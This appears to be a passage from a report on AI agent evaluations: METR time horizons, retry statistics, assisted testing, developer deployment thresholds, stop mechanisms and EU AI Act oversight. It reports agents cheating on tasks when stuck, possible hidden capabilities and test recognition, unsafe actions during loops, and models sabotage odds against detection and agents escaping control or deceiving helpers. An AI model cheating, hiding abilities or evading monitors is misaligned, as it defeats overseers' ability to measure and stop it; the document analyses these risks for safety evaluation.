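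- **Interrupted runs allowed to continue.** Researchers would copy the agent and its files at the moment a user stepped in, then let the copy carry on in isolation. If the copy finished the task correctly and safely, the intervention probably wasn't needed.
- **Planted mistakes.** Harmless test errors, placed at random points in real work, would show how often users notice a problem and whether this changes as they gain experience.

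Larger collections of logs can help with the sampling. *AgentLogs* (2026) links 635,886 sessions, nearly all with Copilot's agent, to the resulting pull requests. It includes sessions that ended in errors or whose changes nobody merged. Researchers could use it to follow the same kinds of task over time and to choose runs for an audit. They would still need people to judge whether the accepted work was correct.

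## What autonomy evaluations measure when agents get stuck

Logs of real use rarely show what an agent could have finished without its users. An autonomy evaluation tests this directly by giving the agent a fixed task, a limited budget and nobody to ask. The best-known measure from such tests is METR's time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can finish, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone.

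### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It ranks tasks by how long they take skilled people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
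2. The agent attempts each task in six separate runs, with a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success for any human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

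The exponent *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 in which the best public models had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours. If both figures lie on one curve, *k* is 2/3 and the horizon for 90% success is 27 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks and the result would depend heavily on any broken ones.

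A 12-hour horizon means an average success rate of 50% on 12-hour tasks, not a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest estimates

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That length doubles about every 3.6 months. In Metavert's comparison of earlier models, the 80% horizon was four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the ratio still holds,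 the 80% horizon would be 4 to 10 hours.

All of these numbers are rough. The human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. METR (2026) counted only 31 of the 228 tasks in the previous set as taking a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for five of those. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* about not taking the exact number literally.

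Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

People also get stuck on these tasks, but METR averages only the successful human attempts, while it counts every failed run against the agent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed human attempts, which raised the agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend looks more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves.

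Horizons in ordinary work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for the tasks their employees actually assign. Faisal reports the results as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam compares these extrapolations with results on real requests, so the two sets of figures don't come from the same tasks, and some of the requests may have been vague or impossible.

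METR's original tasks are self-contained, state exactly what counts as success, and need no knowledge that only a user has, so an agent that never asks a question loses nothing on them. The same habit ruined most agents' scores on HiL-Bench. METR's November update adds some open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent doing such work has no failing test to show that it is stuck.

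### What loops and broken environments do to a score

In a pass rate, a run counts as a failure whether the agent loops until its budget runs out, gives a wrong answer, or correctly reports after five steps that the environment is broken.

Stuck runs can shorten an 80% time horizon proportionally more than a 50% one. If one run in ten fails because of a loop or a broken environment, regardless of task length, every success rate falls by a tenth of its value. On the curve above, the 50% horizon then drops from 12 hours to 8.6, and the 80% horizon drops from 90 minutes to 32. (A newly fitted curve would give slightly different values.) The 80% horizon shrinks more because it allows only two failures in ten, and stuck runs account for one of them. Real loops probably affect long tasks more, since a long run gives the agent more chances to get stuck.

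Raising the budget helps stuck agents only if they eventually recover. In the joint testing exercise, doubling Model E's token limit barely changed its score, and a larger step budget produced no late successes in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026). But a budget can also be too small for an agent that is making steady progress, so METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. Evaluators could also report how many runs hit the limit and how many of those were still producing new information near the end.

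The harness also affects the score. Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness for it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. A time horizon thus describes a model in a setup that suits it. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to more than 96%, so a user with a cruder harness may get much weaker results than the time horizon suggests.

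Faulty test environments are common enough that METR often has to restart runs or repair tasks. Seah and colleagues separately analyze bugs in the virtual machines of their cybersecurity tests. In the other half of that exercise, on fraud and data leaks, annotators could mark a run "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to judge. The pass rate formula still divides by all tasks, so each NA makes the agent look less safe, even though nobody knows what it would have done.

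Rerunning the faulty cases gives a fairer measure of ability, but it also discards evidence of whether the agent reports a broken environment, loops or tries to get around the fault. ImpasseBench breaks environments on purpose to collect this evidence. Evaluators could use the reruns for the main score and separately publish how the agent behaved in the original runs.

Getting stuck can raise an agent's score as well as lower it, because a stuck agent may cheat. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Without this review, some agents would get credit for runs in which they had given up on doing the task properly.

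### Why retries aren't independent

METR's six runs are separate, so nothing from a failed run carries over to the next. But when a user tells an agent to try again in the same conversation, the failed attempt remains in the context.

Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks at the first attempt. If it gets three independent attempts at each, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 78.4%

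If the failed attempt misleads the agent, so that the second and third attempts each succeed only 20% of the time, the chance is:

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 61.6%

An evaluator who measured first attempts and assumed independence would overstate the agent's success by 16.8 percentage points.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this idea into the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. An attempt consists of *T* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in any attempt that follows a failure. The chances of success per attempt are then *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ, and the chance of succeeding within *K* attempts is:

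1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang applied the model to published results on SWE-bench Verified for a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three, 17.4 points more than it did. In the model, the actual result implies that each retry had only an 11.3% chance of success. If each attempt takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry.

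The overestimate is real, but the data don't show that contamination caused it. Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because Yang calculated the retry rate from the same 81.2% that the model reproduces. Yang also treats Verdent's retries as sharing one context because Verdent's report describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", but that phrase doesn't show whether the agent could see its earlier failures.

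Differences between tasks could explain the result just as well. If Verdent always solved 69.3% of the bugs, never solved 17.1%, and had an even chance on the remaining 13.6%, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, with every attempt starting from a clean context. GPT-5's results near its time horizon show that tasks can divide this way, since it always solved a third of them and never solved another third.

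Yang's own comparison points in the same direction. Two other agents made fresh attempts, where no contamination was possible, and the assumption of independence did even worse:

| Agent | Attempts | Solved at first attempt | Solved within all attempts | Forecast if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 3 consecutive | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 5 fresh | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
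| OpenHands | 5 fresh | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Yang attributes the last two gaps to task difficulty, which the model leaves out. The sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable because the number of attempts differs, but task difficulty must account for at least some of Verdent's gap too.

Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry. This is bound to help in the model, where a past failure can only raise the error rate. In reality, a failure may also contain a useful error message, and Gumaan objects that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* tested clearing the context while leaving the agent's files unchanged. The agent solved none of 20 attempts with the reset, compared with one of 20 without it. The reset removed the error that had been ending runs, but the agents then failed in other ways. The test had too few successes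 to detect a modest benefit, and any bad edits remained in the files.

A better experiment would take tasks an agent has just failed and randomly assign each to a retry in the same context or a fresh start with restored files. Task difficulty would be about equal in both groups, so any difference in success would come from the context and files left by the failed attempt. Until evaluators do this routinely, they should at least measure success on repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from the first attempt, and state whether the context and files carried over.

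### Tests that allow help

An unaided test measures what an agent can do when nobody answers its questions. Most users can answer them, so one agent may be much more useful to them than another with the same unaided score. The first may need only one fact to finish the tasks it failed, while the second would fail them whatever it was told.

Tests can allow help in several ways. The most limited is to give credit for asking. In the joint exercise's tasks on data leaks, an agent passed an underspecified task if it asked for clarification, but the test doesn't show whether it could have used the answer. HiL-Bench supplies answers, and the agent then has to finish the work. A tester can also give hints the agent didn't request, which shows whether it can recover when it hasn't noticed that it's stuck.

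METR has begun to test people and models together. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active human time to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, but its design is useful because it limits human time rather than the agent's, so any time a user spends rescuing a stuck model counts against the eight hours.

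The pilot's headline figure doesn't show where the saving came from. Fable 5 may get stuck less often, recover with less help, or simply write faster programs. To separate these, a report would need to include more than a final score. The table gives an invented example for two agents that look identical in an unaided test of 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | 50 | 50 |
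| Solved with help available | 55 | 80 |
| Questions a person answered | 5 | 40 |
| Corrections the agent didn't ask for | 15 | 0 |
| Total human time | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Median steps between evidence of an impasse and stopping or asking | 60 | 4 |
| Runs with an unsafe action | 6 | 1 |

Both agents needed two hours of human help, but that came to 24 minutes for each additional task with Agent A and four minutes with Agent B. Agent A's helper also had to watch for trouble, because the agent hadn't asked a question before most of the interventions. This matters when deciding whether to leave an agent unattended.

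Evaluators need to count each kind of human help separately. Answering a question about the required page size differs from repairing the test server, approving a risky action or writing the patch. If the helper writes the patch, the task shows little about the agent, and the report should list the task as a human takeover even if the tests pass.

Time lost after an impasse is the hardest entry to measure. ImpasseBench's designers can mark the step at which the evidence becomes sufficient only because they planted the barriers. For an ordinary task, a reviewer would have to find that step afterwards, and two reviewers may disagree by many steps. Planting known barriers in a small share of the tasks would give a more reliable figure. The count of unsafe actions should include attempts that the system blocked, because the next system may not block them.

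The evaluator should also give the unaided agent the same total budget as the aided one. Otherwise, part of the rise from 50 to 80 in the example might have come from the extra time and attempts that usually accompany help.

### Does human help make results hard to reproduce?

The most serious objection to assisted tests is that the score can reflect the helper as much as the agent. A patient expert may rescue an agent that a hurried novice would abandon, and someone who has seen ten runs of the same task will give better hints in the eleventh.

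More tasks won't solve this. If *n* is the number of tasks, *m* the number of helpers, *p* the success rate and *s* the standard deviation in success between helpers, the standard error of the average is roughly:

√(*s*²/*m* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose the success rate averages about 50% and varies between helpers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With four helpers and 400 tasks, the standard error is 5.6 points. Quadrupling the number of tasks would reduce it only to 5.2 points, while quadrupling the number of helpers would reduce it to 3.5. Assisted tests therefore need many helpers, randomly assigned to agents, which makes the tests expensive. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days for a pre-release test and used five tasks. Recruiting and training a group of helpers on that schedule would be hard.

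Scripted help is cheaper and much easier to repeat. The evaluator writes the answers in advance and either releases each one only when the agent asks for it or gives every agent the same series of hints after the same number of steps. But scripted help is less realistic. HiL-Bench's simulated human rejected some valid questions, and a script can't detect that an agent has misunderstood the answer. A sensible compromise would be to rank agents with scripted help and check the ranking with real people on a smaller sample.

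Unaided tests depend on human decisions too. METR's staff choose the harness, repair broken tasks and decide which successes were cheating. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in the times recorded for humans, if as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Still, help adds another source of variation, and it would distort a test of what an agent could do when nobody is cooperating with it. Every report should keep the unaided score, measured with the same tasks and limits for every model, and present the assisted results beside it with a full record of who helped, when and how.

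## What looping implies for deployment thresholds

A deployment threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must change how it releases a system or a user must change how they supervise it. A developer's threshold marks the point where an agent becomes dangerous, while a user's marks the point where it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

An agent's user needs to know how it usually performs and how badly it can fail, while its developer needs to know the most it can do, so looping matters differently to them. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 19 of every 20 attempts to break into a well-protected computer system and succeeds in the other one. A security team testing its own defenses couldn't rely on it, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

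### How three developers define dangerous autonomy

The main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. These are the companies' own policies, and all three include thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic includes them because faster AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner.

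| Developer | Threshold for AI research | What it implies about human help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) | frequent rescues by researchers would rule this out |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | any amount of help is compatible |
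| OpenAI, High | the model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | people still direct the work |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | the speed test is compatible with any amount of help |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | any amount of help is compatible |
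| Google DeepMind, automation | the model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same total cost | frequent rescues by the team would rule this out |

None of the three policies limits how often people may step in. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks has the clearest reference to human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". An agent that needed a hint every few hours could still fit that description. Astra became the first model at this level in September 2026.

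Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work. It applies to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, so an agent could meet it despite getting stuck fairly often.

These definitions may change. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. Anthropic's dates from July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

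Anthropic's acceleration threshold is the clearest example of why a single agent's loops can't show whether a threshold has been crossed. Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold. A company could reach that pace with agents that often loop, provided its staff intervened quickly enough.

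In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold itself and didn't seem close to replacing the research staff. The two judgments are compatible because a trend across models can also meet the threshold.

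That trend is hard to measure. METR calculated from the unredacted version of an August report that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as crossing it, citing METR's later estimate of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3.

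Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for security threats, and submit the findings to outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy was firmer because it included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

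### Does getting stuck make an agent safe?

An agent that can't finish long tasks without people seems unable to run a research program, carry out a long cyberattack or escape human control. A developer might therefore argue that such an agent is below the dangerous level. This assumes that:

- the tests drew out the agent's full ability
- a better harness wouldn't remove the loops
- many separate attempts can't replace one persistent agent
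- the agent does no harm while it is stuck

#### Full ability

A test can show that an agent is able to do a task, but not that it is unable, since an agent that gets stuck in one setup might succeed in another. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. Yet METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability without more hard tasks.

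Based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. Both judgments are reasonable, but a count of stuck runs alone wouldn't justify them.

A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that they might. It also notes that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

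#### A better harness

Harness changes have greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, and some of these changes require little more than adjusting a setting. A developer that measures looping with one harness therefore can't assume the result will hold for every customer who builds a different one.

The improvement isn't guaranteed, though. ToolPulse often got agents to change course without helping them repair more bugs. A harness can easily block a repeated call, but it can't supply an idea the model doesn't have. A developer can test whether the loops are hiding real ability by rerunning the dangerous tasks with a harness that preserves history, blocks repeats and restores a clean state after failures.

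People can also act as part of the harness. An attacker is usually willing to help the agent they are using, so the agent's need for human help offers little protection if that help is easy to give, and much more if only a rare specialist could provide it. Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons already make this distinction, with one for models that help people with basic technical training and another for models that could replace scarce experts. Nobody would knowingly help an agent that was trying to escape control, so its need for help is more reassuring in that case, unless it can deceive someone into helping.

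#### Many attempts

When results can be checked, thousands of agents can succeed even if nearly every one of them fails, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed. Many cyberattacks meet this condition because the attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

Sabotage inside a company is different, because a failed attempt may give the agent away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the company notices each failure with probability *d* and then stops the agents for good. Every attempt either succeeds, gets noticed or leaves the agents free to try again. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of success before the company notices is:

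*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

If *q* is 1% and the company never notices a failure, the agents will eventually succeed. Their chance of success drops to about 9% if the company notices 10% of failures, and to about 2% if it notices half. An agent's unreliability therefore protects the company mainly when someone is watching for failures. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that agents don't learn from failures, so it understates the chances of agents that do.

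#### Harm while stuck

A stuck agent isn't always harmless, as the unsafe requests in ImpasseBench and the rule violations in Lee and colleagues' office tasks showed.

Many of the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also had impossible tasks. At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article included another view, that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives control of an operating system. Either way, an agent can fail at its task and do serious damage in the same run.

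### The case for counting dependence on people

An agent's dependence on people is still relevant. If an agent consistently breaks down during projects of several weeks, even with a good harness and many attempts, it can't currently replace a research staff. Anthropic accepts this kind of evidence in its policy, where an early argument that a model won't commit catastrophic sabotage may rely heavily on the model's limits while the risk is "merely plausible". If failures never counted as evidence, no test could show that a model was below a threshold, so the threshold couldn't be used to tell models apart.

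Counting human help would also make thresholds easier to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist precisely enough to test for one. It adds that in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly finds that the company relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. An evaluator could much more easily verify a count, for example that agents finished 40 of 100 research tasks without help and that a researcher had to rescue another 30.

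Rescue counts might also give earlier warning of faster progress. Benchmark trends show it only after the research behind it is finished, as Zinner points out. A drop in rescues could show up while the research is still going on, though evaluators would need to make sure that staff hadn't just stopped paying attention.

An agent's dependence on people is good evidence of limited autonomy once the developer has made a serious effort to remove that dependence. The effort should include several harnesses, many attempts, and helpers with the skills a likely attacker would have. The conclusion also needs an expiry date, because a new harness can change it even if the model stays the same.

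### When a user can leave an agent alone

For ordinary work, the first thing to consider is what a stuck agent could do before anyone stops it. Suppose a stuck agent takes *v* actions a minute, a share *r* of them cause harm, and each harmful action does *D* of lasting damage. If *T* minutes pass before the agent stops, the expected damage is:

*v* × *r* × *D* × *T*

A hypothetical agent that issues refunds for an online shop gets stuck and makes ten refunds a minute. One in 50 wrongly gives away $100, so the shop loses an average of $20 a minute. If someone checks on the agent once an hour, the average delay is 30 minutes and the average loss is $600. An alert that takes one minute to trigger and reaches a person who responds within ten reduces the average loss to at most $220. If the shop can recover 90% of the money, that falls to at most $22. Slowing the agent to one refund a minute would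 reduce the loss as much as cutting the delay by nine-tenths.

The formula doesn't work for an action that does all its damage at once, which needs approval beforehand, as explained earlier. The requirements therefore depend on the work:

| Work | Main risk if the agent gets stuck | Minimum for unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a copy of the code | wasted time and money | a budget limit, and a review before the code goes live |
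| Issuing refunds | losses that build up quickly | a cap on total refunds, alerts, and a person on call |
| Emailing customers | messages that nobody can take back | approval of each batch, and a limit on its size |
| Changing the live database | permanent loss of data | a tested backup, and approval of each destructive command |

The budget limit contains the harm in the first job, so an agent that loops in a fifth of its runs might be acceptable there, but even very rare looping could make an agent unfit for the last job.

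The means of stopping a run must be outside the agent's control, and someone should test it before it is needed. It should also stop any other agents or scheduled jobs the agent has started. If the monitor fails or nobody answers a request for approval, the run should pause by default. When a sudden stop could itself do damage, such as while moving data between two systems, the run must stop in a state from which a person can safely continue.

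The person responsible must know enough to recognize a bad action, have the authority to stop it, and have few enough agents to watch. Most testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests let a dangerous command through, so a company should plant mistakes to check that its supervisors notice them.

A trial on the user's own tasks can show whether the agent is ready, but rare failures take many runs to rule out. If 1% of runs ended in a serious failure, the agent would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without one. A user who wants to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 runs in a row without a serious failure. Those runs need to be similar to the later work and checked well enough to catch failures.

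### OpenAI's November safeguards

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out new safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They cover three stages:

1. **Research.** Models train in isolated environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.
2. **Use inside the company.** OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely.
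3. **Use by customers.** OpenAI adds protection against misuse and harmful behavior on a large scale.

The July incident showed that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools. Constantin put the computing overhead of the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August at about 20%.

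OpenAI also has a central system for stopping its research models, described in *Control Room*, that is connected to every research job that runs a model. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also halts if the system goes down. Halting on failure is a sensible default, because otherwise an attack that disabled the system would leave the agents running.

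Thirty-five seconds is long enough for an agent to make about a dozen more tool calls at the pace of Ark's pagination repair, which was about one every three seconds. The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert that didn't lead to the expected stop. A faster switch wouldn't have helped there without a clear rule about who must act on an alert.

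OpenAI has also begun to ask for written evidence before training continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal it is still working towards. These measures apply to OpenAI's own models and computers, so a business that runs an agent in its own harness still has to arrange its own way to stop the agent and a supervisor for it.

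### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, guard against trusting its output too readily, and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

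These provisions come close to the requirements above, but neither article states how fast a supervisor must respond or how many agents one person may watch. They also apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that repairs an online shop would normally fall outside them, even if it could delete the shop's data.

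The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for loss of control and a procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting serious incidents. The duties under the Act concern a model's overall risks, so they don't specify when a particular business may leave an agent unattended.
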